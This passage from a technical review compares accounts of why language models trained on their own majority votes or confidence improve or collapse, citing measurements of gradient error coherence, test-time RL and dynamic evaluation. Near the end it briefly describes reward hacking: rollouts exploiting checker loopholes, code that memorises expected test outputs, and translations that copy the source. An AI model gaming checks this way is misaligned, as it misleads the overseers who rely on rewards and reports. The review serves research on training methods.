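| 40 | 261 | 261 |

(Their paper gives the last total as 235, but its counts add up to 261 correct and 235 wrong answers, so the two totals appear to have been swapped.) By step 20, the model was getting credit for 28 more answers without solving more problems. Tent's early gains come from classifying more images correctly, and a classifier has no format to get wrong. The two accuracy curves look alike, but here they rise for different reasons.

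Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to overconfidence, suggesting that the model increasingly commits to its first idea. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often introduce a second thought, became rarer during training. In Qwen3-1.7B, their frequency fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 steps. This drop could also be a side effect of whatever damages the model's reasoning.

They also blended a base model with its instruction-trained version in different proportions. The base model, with an initial entropy of 0.812, improved clearly when trained on its own confidence, while the instruction-trained model, at 0.377, gained little or nothing. He et al. object that high entropy can't be what protects a model from collapse, since in their runs the base models started with higher entropy and collapsed sooner. The two results are compatible, because a model with higher initial entropy may gain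 more from sharpening and still collapse sooner.

### Training on one problem at a time

To see what sharpening does to individual answers, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems, with 100 updates per problem. The reward was the average log-probability of the tokens rather than a majority vote, so these runs do not test the theorem directly. After each update, they checked the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable next token.

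In 22 of the 25 runs, this answer stayed correct or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. It changed from wrong to correct in two runs and from correct to wrong in one. The outcome seemed to depend on whether the rollout with the highest reward was usually correct. That rollout was mostly correct in the two runs that improved, even though the model's top answer was wrong at the start. In the run that got worse, the rollout with the highest reward alternated between correct and wrong.

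This supports the claim that sharpening mostly amplifies existing preferences, but it shows no general decline. More answers improved than got worse, though only three changed, so the difference could be due to chance.

He and colleagues next picked six problems on which the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong and trained on each of them alone. They tracked two other problems that the model initially got wrong, and it came to answer both correctly, even though the training had made it surer of a mistake. Those two problems had also improved when trained on directly, so their answers were probably easy to change. Still, the result shows that an update on one prompt can change the model's leading answer to another.

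### Why fixed majorities cannot explain the fall

The theorem omits that influence between prompts, so it does not predict a collapse. He and colleagues do not discuss this, but it follows from their first assumption. If every prompt's majority answer stays fixed, a fully sharpened model gives that answer every time. Its accuracy on the training prompts then equals the accuracy of the first majority vote, which is normally higher than that of a single rollout.

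Suppose that the correct answer has a probability of 0.5 and is the most common one on 60 of 100 prompts, and has a probability of 0.1 on the other 40. Average accuracy starts at 34%. Sharpening raises the probability of the correct answer to 1 on the 60 prompts and lowers it to 0 on the 40, so accuracy ends at 60%. It could briefly reach 64% if the 60 prompts converge first. Under the theorem, accuracy can therefore rise and then fall slightly, but it cannot end below 34% in this example. With fixed majorities, accuracy could end below its starting point only if the correct answer were a frequent runner-up on many prompts, so that voting did worse than a single rollout from the start.

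A classifier's accuracy depends only on which class it ranks first, so sharpening its prediction for each picture separately would not change its accuracy. In both classifiers and language models, a collapse requires updates on some inputs to change the top-ranked answer on others, which can happen because all inputs share the same weights.

Leading answers do change over full training runs. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that the majority answer was correct much less often as three Qwen models trained on their own votes. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model trained on science problems gave the final answer 0 to two unrelated questions, one about a sugar solution and one about a rotating wheel. Its reasoning contained the correct result each time, but all the rollouts ended in 0 and received the full reward.

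Measurements by He and colleagues also support this. They define collapse as reward accuracy below 1%, and all seven models in one of their comparisons reached that level. When a majority answer is correct, every reward based on it is correct too, so reward accuracy can't be lower than the share of majorities that are correct. If the majorities had stayed fixed, fewer than 1% of the first votes could have been correct, which is hard to believe of models that can solve competition problems at all.

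Majorities can also change for the better. He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 using its own votes. Before training, a majority vote among 1,024 rollouts was correct 50.8% of the time, so accuracy should have settled there if the majorities had stayed fixed. After training, single rollouts were correct 68.1% of the time. They present this as evidence that the method does more than make answers consistent. It also means that their first assumption failed in one of their most successful runs.

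The timing of the declines makes the theorem an even less likely explanation, because it describes repeated updates on the same prompt:

| Run | Start of decline, or collapse | Problems used by then | Share of one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, confidence rewards | decline from about step 20 | 2,560 of 7,500 | 0.34 |
| Shafayat and colleagues, votes on DAPO | decline from step 400–600 | 6,400–9,600 of 17,398 | 0.37–0.55 |
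| He and colleagues, votes among 32 rollouts | collapse by step 180 | 11,520 of about 17,000 | 0.68 |

If each pass uses every problem once, these models began to collapse before training on any problem twice. A single small step on a prompt could not have made the model nearly certain of its answer, so training on some prompts must have sharpened the answers to others.

Shafayat and colleagues in effect tested this directly by having the original 7B model vote once on every problem and using the winning answers as fixed labels throughout training. The labels contained the same mistakes as the first votes, but training became much more stable and reached an accuracy comparable to that of training with continually renewed votes. The initial errors were therefore not enough to cause the collapse. It required labels that changed with the model, because only then does drifting towards the same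 answer for every problem also make the reward count that answer as correct.

A result from He and colleagues shows that fixed labels do not guarantee safety. They generated eight rollouts for each of 1,024 problems, fixed the rewards, and made 1,024 updates without sampling again. The majority-vote reward reached 1.0, but accuracy on all three competitions dropped to zero. However, the rollouts were also fixed, so the model was learning from text it might no longer have produced. He and colleagues designed the run as an extreme case to test whether the optimum in their formula was reachable. The competition problems had received no votes, so the theorem does not apply to them.

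The paper defends the first assumption by arguing that the leading answer only gains probability and therefore stays in the lead. This argument is sound when the model trains on a single prompt, which is how He and colleagues checked it. They come closest to addressing larger sets when they explain why small ones are safe. They suggest that training on a few problems causes local changes that leave the model's general behaviour intact, whereas training on many shifts its behaviour as a whole. Shafayat and colleagues give a reason to expect that shift to be harmful. Once all rollouts for a prompt agree, that prompt stops contributing to the update, but a large dataset keeps supplying new prompts on which they disagree. Giving the same answer to every prompt would make the rollouts agree on all of them, and on hard problems this may be easier to learn than the mathematics.

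The same-mechanism view is more convincing in this form than as a theorem about sharpening. Classifiers and language models share an objective that rewards constant output, and in both, changing the weights for one input affects the output on others. Whether those effects add up remains open, and the errors-that-cancel view disputes that they do. In October 2026, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* still described the question of when training without labels works as unsettled.

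## The case that wrong self-labels mostly cancel out

The errors-that-cancel view, that the side effects of wrong labels on other prompts mostly cancel out, starts from gains that sharpening alone cannot explain.

### Gains without true answers

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on a test's questions without the answer key, a method they call test-time reinforcement learning. For each question, the model generates 64 responses, and the most common answer becomes the label. The update uses 32 of these responses and rewards those that match the label. Training makes ten passes over MATH-500 and eighty over the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

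On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 83.4% on single rollouts and from 66.4% to 85.2% by majority vote among 64 rollouts. Sharpening alone would have left the vote at 66.4% and raised single rollouts only to that level. The model also improved on benchmarks it had not trained on, and a run trained with the true test answers did only slightly better.

Some of the gain probably comes from learning to finish an answer properly. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each difficulty level of MATH-500 separately, it started at 25.9% on the easiest problems, barely above its 22.3% on the hardest. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, against a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy was 71.2%. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) notes that Qwen's maths models often start at or near zero because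 they follow instructions badly, which inflates their gains. Instruction-tuned models give a cleaner estimate. In *TTVS*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) ran TTRL on three such models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and measured gains of 7 to 8 points on MATH-500. That is much less than 37 points, but still a lot for training without reference answers.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar gains with Tent's own objective. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 35,000 maths problems to minimise token entropy, either directly, as Tent does, or through a reward. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose from 24.9% to 40.2% with the direct method and to 42.9% with the reward. Two standard methods that used true answers reached 42.1% and 43.9%. However, the researchers stopped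 their reinforcement learning runs early, based on a validation set, so any later decline would not appear in those results.

Entropy minimisation also works on code, where voting is impractical because two correct programs rarely match word for word. *Learning on the Job* (2025) left majority voting out of its coding tests because voting needs structured answers.

Agarwal and colleagues say entropy minimisation works only when confidence tracks correctness and the model is already capable at the task. They tested the first condition by asking Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict a person's views from that person's earlier statements. Its accuracy barely moved, from 65.9% to at most 66.3%. For the second, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 40.6% to 52.0% with true answers, but only to 42.2% with the best form of entropy minimisation. On Minerva, another maths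 benchmark, every form of entropy minimisation lowered its accuracy.

Zuo and colleagues attribute their gains partly to what they call lucky hits, where a wrong label still produces a correct reward. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's first majority votes were right on only 37% of the problems, yet reward accuracy was 92%. Suppose the true answer is 7 and ten rollouts end in 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. The vote picks 3, so both 3s wrongly get a reward of 1 and the 7 wrongly gets 0. The other seven rollouts correctly get 0, so 70% of the rewards are accurate although the label is wrong.

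This explanation is incomplete. The average reward in the example is 0.2, so each rollout that answered 3 gets a weight of +0.8 and every other rollout gets −0.2. The update therefore makes only 3, a wrong answer, more likely. High reward accuracy doesn't explain why the model is better at mathematics after such updates.

### A wrong label within a large batch

Wilson and colleagues propose that the effect of a wrong label depends on the rest of the batch, because each update adds up the gradients of every prompt in the batch. For two Qwen3 models with batches of 64 to 128 prompts, a prompt's own gradient caused only 0.09% to 0.38% of the change in its output. For a Llama model with batches of 64, it caused 0.83%. Other prompts caused nearly all of the remaining change.

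In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, 164 of the 256 prompts had both correct and incorrect rollouts, and the majority answer was wrong on 76 of those. Wilson and colleagues calculated that on 82% of the 76, the rest of the batch would outweigh the wrong label and the majority-vote update would still raise the expected true reward.

To find out when this works, they compare two updates computed from the same rollouts, G(vote) with majority-vote rewards and G(true) with rewards based on the true answers:

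G(vote) = (1 − λ) G(true) + E, with E at right angles to G(true)

The shrinkage λ is the fraction of the true-answer update that is lost when the model trains on the vote. The misdirection is the ratio R = ‖E‖/‖G(true)‖. With λ = 0.1 and R = 0.2, for example, the model takes 90% of the intended step and also moves sideways by 20% of the intended step's length. Moderate shrinkage acts like a lower learning rate, but misdirection changes what the model learns.

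How large E becomes depends on error coherence, which is how far the errors on different prompts push the weights in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues measure coherence, ρ, by the average alignment between pairs of vectors. It is 0 when the vectors are unrelated on average and 1 when they are identical. The sum of n vectors with a root-mean-square length of s then has the squared length

‖v₁ + … + vₙ‖² = n s² (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

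For 256 vectors of length 1, the sum has length 16 if ρ = 0 and 256 if ρ = 1. If ρ = 0.02, the length is 39.5, more than twice the length at ρ = 0, because a slight alignment adds up over many pairs.

Their Proposition 2 applies this formula to both parts of the update. If a fraction ε of B prompts has a wrong majority label, εB error vectors make up E, while all B prompts contribute to G(true). Dividing one squared length by the other gives

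R² = ε · (s_e²/s_g²) · (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

Here s_e is the typical length of the sideways errors and ρ_e is their coherence, while s_g and ρ_g are the same quantities for the true-answer gradients.

With equal lengths, an error rate of 30%, 256 prompts and a coherence of 0.02 for the true-answer gradients, incoherent errors give R² = 0.3/6.1, so the misdirection is about 0.22. An error coherence of 0.045 multiplies the numerator by 4.4 and raises the misdirection to about 0.47. Without shrinkage, the update turns by about 13 degrees in the first case and 25 degrees in the second.

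Increasing the batch to 2,560 prompts reduces the misdirection to 0.08 if the errors are incoherent, but only to 0.45 if their coherence is 0.045. A large enough batch makes incoherent errors negligible, however common they are, but coherent errors leave a misdirection of at least about ε(s_e/s_g)√(ρ_e/ρ_g) at any batch size.

### Measuring the errors

Wilson and colleagues measured these gradients in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They could not simply expect the vote update and the true-answer update to be parallel, since even two true-answer updates from different prompts point in noticeably different directions. They therefore split the prompts into halves and calculated

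c = X / √(YZ)

X is the cosine between the vote update on one half and the true-answer update on the other. Y is the cosine between the two true-answer updates, and Z is the cosine between the two vote updates. Dividing X by √(YZ) gives c, which corrects for the noise from using a limited number of prompts. A c of 1 means the vote and true-answer updates agree in direction on average.

| Model | True vs true (Y) | Vote vs true (X) | c, with 95% interval |
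|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 1.00 (0.99–1.01) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 1.00 (0.97–1.04) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.01 (0.97–1.02) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 1.00 (0.92–1.07) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.01 (0.94–1.07) |

An estimated cosine can exceed 1, even though a true cosine cannot. The result is tight for the smallest Qwen model but looser for the Llama models, where a cosine of 0.92 would still allow a turn of 23 degrees.

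The errors had almost no coherence. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the coherence of the true-answer gradients was 0.022 on prompts where the majority answer was correct and 0.0066 on prompts where it was wrong. For the errors, it was 0.0004 and 0.0002, about what a random reward produced.

Wilson and colleagues also deliberately corrupted true labels in rollouts from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Flipping each reward independently with probability ε changes its expected value from r to (1 − 2ε)r + ε. Subtracting the average reward removes the constant ε, so the expected update keeps its direction but its length is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. At a flip rate of 30%, 40% of the length remains. For comparison, they flipped about as many rewards using a single rule, which marked the longest correct rollouts as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as correct.

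| Rewards flipped | c, random flips | c, flips by the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The shared rule favours short answers on every prompt, so its errors add up. At 30%, the cosine between the update and the true direction is slightly negative. Errors perpendicular to the true direction could not cause this alone, because they leave the update's component along that direction unchanged. The shrinkage must therefore exceed 1, so coherent errors can cancel the useful part of an update as well as divert it.

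However, coherence alone does not determine how well a reward works. A learned reward model had the most coherent errors in the comparison (0.054), but its c was 0.98. Rewarding length had less coherent errors (0.014) and a c of −0.42. The size of the errors and how directly they oppose the true-answer update also matter.

The close match between votes and true answers is less impressive than it looks, partly because the main comparison for Qwen3-4B-Base leaves out 92 of the 256 prompts. On each of those prompts, all rollouts earned the same true reward, apparently because all were wrong. True answers give no training signal in such cases, but a vote can still reward a wrong answer. When Wilson and colleagues included these prompts, c stayed at 0.99, but misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The vote update also became longer, so the angle between the two updates in that batch grew only from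 about 22 to 28 degrees.

At the first step of training, a third of the rollouts had no readable final answer. Both rewards give those rollouts 0, so both push the model towards readable answers. Some of the shared direction may therefore concern format rather than mathematics.

Better formatting is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Wilson and colleagues tested the model on 134 hard MATH-500 problems. At first, the majority answer among 64 rollouts was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps of training on votes, the majority was correct on 13 of those 66 (19.7%), compared with 7.3% from resampling alone. Unreadable answers are excluded from the vote, so better formatting could not easily have produced this change. Nearly all of the 134 problems were absent from the training data, so what the model learned on other problems must have helped. This could also explain how TTRL raised the accuracy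 of its own majority.

### Why a classifier's errors may add up

Wrong answers to maths problems tend to be as varied as the problems. A model may wrongly answer 12 to one problem and 3/5 to another. There is no obvious reason for these two errors to push the weights the same way. But under severe distribution shift, a classifier's wrong labels tend to fall on a few classes. If thirty noisy pictures of different things are all labelled "cat", the gradient from each one raises the score for "cat". Changing a shift parameter β that feeds into this score would raise the score for every picture.

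Wilson and colleagues measured only language models, so the claim that classifier errors are more coherent is an inference. The two-dimensional example by Press and colleagues gives it some support, because incoherent errors would have averaged out over the 300,000 points in each update. The harmful part of the update must therefore have had a common direction.

Multiple-choice questions allow a rough test within language models, because their wrong answers also fall on a few options. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, ran TTRL on five models. They reported accuracy at the end of a fixed number of passes instead of picking the best point. Here are their results for MATH-500, where the model writes its own answer, and for the maths part of MMLU-Pro, where it chooses among up to ten options:

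| Model | MATH-500, before → after | MMLU-Pro maths, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 50.7 → 62.3 | 39.5 → 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.5 → 70.9 | 53.6 → 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.0 → 79.5 | 72.4 → 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 73.2 → 77.9 | 55.2 → 65.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 40.3 → 57.4 | 43.5 → collapsed |

All five models improved on MATH-500, where they write their own answers, but three got worse on MMLU-Pro, where they choose among options. The smallest ended at 10.9% on MMLU-Pro, close to what it would score by always picking the same letter. The decline is consistent with errors adding up when there are few possible answers, but the MMLU-Pro runs were also longer, which may have caused it. They took about 3,400 steps, compared with about 625 for MATH-500, based on the batch sizes and numbers of passes.

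Wang and colleagues also tested the entropy reward from *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*. Across their six benchmarks, 23 of 30 runs with this reward collapsed or ended below their starting accuracy, compared with 7 of 30 for TTRL. They count a run as collapsed if training broke down before the final checkpoint. The paper that proposed the reward had reported gains across model families, sizes and benchmarks, so the results may depend heavily on which checkpoint is evaluated.

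The view that errors cancel would predict this gap between the two rewards, because a majority vote goes wrong only on prompts where the majority is wrong, while a confidence reward favours a particular kind of response on every prompt. For self-certainty, a reward related to low entropy, Wilson and colleagues measured a c of 0.94 to 0.97 on Qwen models after correcting for answer length, but only 0.76 to 0.79 on the two Llama models. This may help explain why Agarwal and colleagues gained so little from entropy minimisation on Llama, although the Llama models that Wilson and colleagues measured were also the only instruction-tuned ones.

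### How long the match lasts

Wilson and colleagues call the match between the two kinds of update local because it concerns single steps. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same prompts, once with votes as labels and once with true answers. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a 64-rollout majority on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with true answers. The gains in single-rollout accuracy were closer, at 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with true answers. Doubling the batch for the vote run did not close the gap at step 10, so the gap must have a cause other than too small a batch.

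One possible cause is that the errors of successive steps point slightly in the same direction. From step 3 to step 11, the errors of different steps had an average cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the true-answer gradients. The formula for summing vectors across prompts also applies across steps. At a cosine of 0.030, the shared part of the errors starts to dominate their sum after about 33 steps, and from then on the total error grows nearly in proportion to the number of steps.

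That alone would not ruin the model. If both coherences stayed constant, the ratio of accumulated error to accumulated signal would settle at about √(0.030/0.400), or 27%, of the single-step ratio. The single-step ratio was between 0.24 and 0.64 at the checkpoints examined, so the accumulated error would be between 7% and 17% of the total true-answer movement. A collapse would require the errors to become more coherent or the useful signal to fade.

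Wilson and colleagues' runs were too short to show whether either happens. They lasted 26 steps, or 6,656 prompts, and the detailed analysis stops at step 20. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on votes, accuracy began to fall after 6,400 to 9,600 prompts. Wilson and colleagues' measurements therefore cover roughly the period in which other runs were still improving. They also report that the randomness of the vote-trained model's output rose sharply after step 15, but they did not analyse that change.

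Fresh labels, taken from the current model, seem to produce more learning per step than the original model's labels, but less stable training. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the same rollouts with the original model's majority answers. These were correct on 33% of prompts, against 35% for the current model's, but produced only 63% of the true-answer update, compared with 98% for the current model's. Wilson and colleagues therefore recommend fresh labels. However, Shafayat and colleagues found training much more stable with the original model's labels.

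TTRL's success on AIME 2024 is harder to explain this way. The test set has only 30 problems, fewer than the 37 to 66 prompts at which Wilson and colleagues found that the shared part of the true-answer gradients starts to dominate. If 63% of the labels are wrong, Proposition 2 gives a misdirection of about 0.63, even with incoherent errors of equal length and a coherence of 0.02 for the true-answer gradients. The model also sees the same problems up to eighty times, which should let their errors accumulate. Accuracy still tripled, so although large batches of varied prompts may help errors cancel, they cannot be the only reason training on votes works.

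### Majorities that are wrong and confident

A majority vote can be wrong for two reasons, which Wang and colleagues separate. The model's favourite answer may be wrong, or the sampled rollouts may fail to reveal the favourite. They analyse questions with two possible answers. If a rollout is correct with probability q, the chance that a vote among m rollouts misses the model's favourite is at most

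e^(−2m(q − ½)²)

With 201 rollouts and q = 0.6, the majority vote is wrong less than 2% of the time. With q = 0.4, the vote finds the model's most likely answer just as reliably, but that answer is wrong, so the label is wrong more than 98% of the time. Adding rollouts makes the vote more likely to pick the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is correct.

*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that voting can amplify noise when the consensus is weak. The votes show how strong a consensus is, but not whether it is correct. Wang and colleagues conclude that a strong but wrong consensus generally can't be identified or corrected without outside supervision. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025, almost all its majority answers were wrong, and agreement among the rollouts rose towards 100% while accuracy fell to zero. Their method, which updates more cautiously where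 agreement is weak, matched or beat the best alternative in 24 of 30 settings but also collapsed in this one.

Their theory treats every wrong majority as harmful, because it adds the share of prompts with wrong majorities to an upper bound on the model's error. Wilson and colleagues' measurements suggest that the actual harm can be much smaller when wrong majorities are unrelated to each other. The two accounts are compatible, since the actual error can be lower than the upper bound.

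Errors with a common cause can reinforce each other instead of cancelling out. Suppose a model wrongly believes that one mile is 1.5 kilometres. The majority answer to many questions about distance, speed and fuel would then be wrong for the same reason, and each update on those answers would strengthen the belief. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail on such widely shared misconceptions, and also when a model returns to the same prompts until their errors accumulate. They did not test either prediction with a training run.

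A trainer needs some true answers to tell which kind of error a model is making, because measuring error coherence means comparing the vote update with the true-answer update. A fairly small sample may be enough. Wilson and colleagues based their estimate for each of the five models on 151 to 636 prompts. Coherence can change as the model learns, so a trainer would need to repeat the measurement during a long run.

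## The case that the source of the learning signal decides

The arguments about sharpening and about errors that cancel both concern a model that trains on its own guesses. The source-of-signal view treats this as a special case. If the rewards or targets come from outside the model, classifiers that train on their own predictions are a poor guide to what will happen, and the more independent the outside source is, the poorer the guide. A proof checker tests a proof without using the model's own judgment of it, and web pages are usually written without the model's help. But when a model grades its own answers, the answer and the grade come from the same weights.

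### Programs, proof checkers and arithmetic

Suppose a puzzle asks for an expression that uses 2, 5 and 7 once each and equals 24, such as (5 + 7) × 2. A short program can check any proposed expression and give a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The formula for majority voting still applies, so the optimum multiplies the odds of the rewarded rollouts by e^(1/β). But here the rewarded rollouts are the correct ones, and a wrong expression earns 0 however often the model repeats it.

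Ending every answer with the number 1, as one vote-trained model did, would therefore earn almost nothing.

He and colleagues argue that external rewards also hold up over long training, because the checker stays the same as the model changes. A compiler applies the same rules to a strong model's code as to a weak one's. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, takes seconds to verify a proof that a mathematician may need years to find. They have not measured this, since their one experiment on external rewards uses the model itself as the judge.

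AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, shows that outside checks can guide weight updates during use. It reached the silver-medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. According to *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes easier problems related to a given test problem, and AlphaProof then trains on them by reinforcement learning.

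A checker's weakness is that it tests only what its designer thought of. In the puzzle above, a checker that evaluates the expression but ignores which numbers it uses would accept "24" as a solution. Similarly, a program that has memorised the expected outputs can pass a set of software tests. Once a single rollout exploits such a loophole, training makes the exploit more common, and the reward rises while the answers get worse. A majority vote, by contrast, rewards a wrong answer only if it is already common. However, people can inspect and repair a checker much more easily than a model's confidence.

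Even comparing two final answers can go wrong. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists known problems with how its scoring program handles intervals, units, equations and number bases. An audit affected the labels of sixteen candidate solutions.

Many tasks have no checker, and no program can decide whether an essay is good or whether advice was wise. He and colleagues describe attempts to get around this. In one method, the model reconstructs the original input from its own output and is rewarded for how well it does so. Another method converts questions and answers from the web into multiple-choice form, so that a program can compare the answer letters. Both methods make more tasks checkable, but they also create new loopholes. In translation, for example, a model can copy the original text instead of translating it, which makes the original very easy to reconstruct.

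### Text that other people wrote

Ordinary text supplies a target for every prediction, because the next word is already on the page. *Dynamic evaluation*, an older technique that Tandon and colleagues trace to Mikolov and Krause, uses this to update a language model while it reads. The model predicts the next token, sees the actual one, and takes a step:

W(t) = W(t−1) − η ∇ℓ(t), where ℓ(t) = −log(probability given to the actual token)

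Here W is the weights and η is the step size. The update looks like Tent's, but the loss includes something that does not come from the model. To see the difference most easily, suppose there are only two possible next tokens, and let p be the probability of the more likely one. The table gives the gradient with respect to the gap between the two raw scores. The step makes the model more confident when the gradient is negative and less confident when it is positive.

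| p | Entropy minimisation | Real text, leading token correct | Real text, leading token wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −0.097 | −0.40 | +0.60 |
| 0.90 | −0.198 | −0.10 | +0.90 |
| 0.99 | −0.045 | −0.01 | +0.99 |

Training on real text, unlike entropy minimisation, lowers the model's confidence whenever its prediction is wrong, and corrects confident mistakes most strongly. If the model gives its leading token probability p and that token is correct a fraction q of the time, the average gradient of the loss with respect to the token's logit is p − q. Training therefore settles where the model's confidence matches how often it is right. Predicting the same token everywhere would give a very high loss, so such degenerate output no longer minimises the objective.

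Dynamic evaluation has its own weakness, because ordinary training prepares a model to predict well with the weights it has, not after further updates. Tandon and colleagues address this by preparing the model for updates during training. They let it update as it reads each document, as it would in use, measure its loss along the way, and adjust the starting weights to reduce that loss. In a toy network without attention (the mechanism that lets a model look back at earlier tokens), updates helped only slightly without this preparation, but with it the network did almost as well as one with full attention.

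The main experiments use a network that attends to the last 8,000 tokens and updates its weights after every 1,000. Only some of the weights in the last quarter of the network change. Each block that changes also has an extra set of fixed weights to preserve what the model learned before.

With 760 million parameters and documents of 8,000 tokens, the model had a loss of 2.805, compared with 2.827 for a standard network, so it gave the actual next token a probability about 2% higher on geometric average. The modified network scored 2.825 without the updates, so the change in design explains very little of the gain. The trained starting weights explain some of it, because in longer documents the advantage appears even before the first update.

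The updates store the gist of a text more than its details. Tandon and colleagues hid a pass-key in 128,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked models with 3 billion parameters to find it. A model with full attention found it 99% of the time. The updating model found it 6% of the time, about as often as a model that could see only the last 8,000 tokens and did not update.

A later paper, *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026), uses the same signal. It points out that the compute needed to send the full gradient through every adapted layer during use is a practical obstacle.

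These results come from short runs, so they are not evidence about long ones. A document of 128,000 tokens gives 128 updates, and the weights are then reset to the original ones before the next document. The long classifier benchmark had roughly 117,000 updates without a reset. The argument that learning from text written by others protects against collapse therefore depends mainly on the form of the loss, which removes one known cause of collapse.

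Training on legitimate targets does not remove forgetting. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, to eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They then continued training the models on unrelated facts. The models soon lost much of their ability to state the invented facts, although they could still recognise many of them. Every training sentence was a legitimate target, so false labels generated by the models themselves cannot explain the loss.

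### When the incoming text comes from a model

Davidson and colleagues expect that language models will soon write or help write most new web content, including much of what a continually learning model would read.

In the simplest case, a model trains on tokens sampled from its own distribution, so q equals p and the average gradient, p − q, is zero. The updates add only noise. If the model samples at a lower temperature, which favours the leading token, q is larger than p for that token and the average step raises confidence, so training on its own text becomes another form of sharpening.

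During long answers, the method Tandon and colleagues propose also updates on tokens the model has just generated. They tested it by giving the model 8,000 tokens from a book and having it generate another 8,000, which allows at most eight updates on its own text. The generated text was more predictable than a full-attention model's, as measured by a separate model, Qwen3-8B. Predictability is a doubtful measure here because repetitive text is also predictable, although the researchers read about 20 samples and found them reasonable.

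Small losses can add up over many generations. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which training on model-generated data made models worse. The usual reply is that the damage comes from throwing away the original data, and that keeping it prevents the loss.

A simple calculation supports the reply. Suppose that each generation learns a single number, the average of n documents, and that sampling error gives this average a variance of σ²/n. If each generation trains only on n documents from its predecessor, it inherits the earlier errors and adds a new one. After t generations the variance is

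t · σ²/n

If the new documents are instead added to a growing pool, the k-th generation moves the average by only 1/k of its new sampling error. The variance is then

(σ²/n) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

If the earlier data is kept, the variance never exceeds 1.645 σ²/n. After 100 generations it is 1.635 σ²/n, even though the original documents make up only 1% of the pool by then. Discarding the earlier data gives a variance of 100 σ²/n after the same number of generations.

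A continually learning model may see each document once and keep no pool. In the same toy setting, let it move a fraction α of the way towards the average of each new batch. If it wrote every document itself, the variance grows by α²σ²/n with each batch and has no limit. If a share h of every batch comes from the original source, the model is repeatedly pulled back and the variance levels off at

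(σ²/n) · α² / (1 − (1 − αh)²)

With α = 0.1 and 10% of the text coming from the original source, this is about half of σ²/n. So a small, steady supply of independent text can replace a stored archive, at least where the errors are random.

The calculation assumes that each new error is unrelated to the last, so it does not apply to errors that many models share. Davidson and colleagues compared GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on stock-market closing prices. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but they failed on the same questions over twice as often as chance would predict. Text from another company's model is therefore not fully independent evidence.

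### Generating and checking

A model that judges its own answers gets no learning signal from outside. He et al. nevertheless class self-verification as an external reward, on the grounds that checking is easier than solving. By the definition used here, it is an intrinsic reward because the model itself produces the verdict. The same is true of an agent that judges its own daily work. The question is whether such a verdict can still partly substitute for an outside check.

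It can if the model is better at recognising correct answers than at producing them. Song and colleagues measure this *generation–verification gap* by sampling many answers, keeping those that the model approves, and calculating

gap = accuracy of the approved answers − accuracy of all answers

Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and approves 80% of its correct answers but only 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it approves 32 correct and 18 wrong ones. The approved answers are therefore 64% correct, a gap of 24 points over the model's overall accuracy. In general, approval multiplies the odds of being correct by the ratio of the two approval rates, here 80/30. If the rates are equal, the gap is zero, however few answers the model approves.

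The gap depends heavily on the task. Davidson and colleagues distinguish computational gaps, where checking takes less work than solving, from factual gaps, which resemble the difference between recognising a name and recalling it. They also describe aesthetic gaps, where a model prefers better writing than it can produce and nobody can measure correctness objectively.

Song and colleagues tested trivia questions and small Sudoku puzzles with four rows and four columns. These are their figures for Qwen2 models, in per cent for accuracy and in percentage points for the gap:

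| Model size | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 13.87 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
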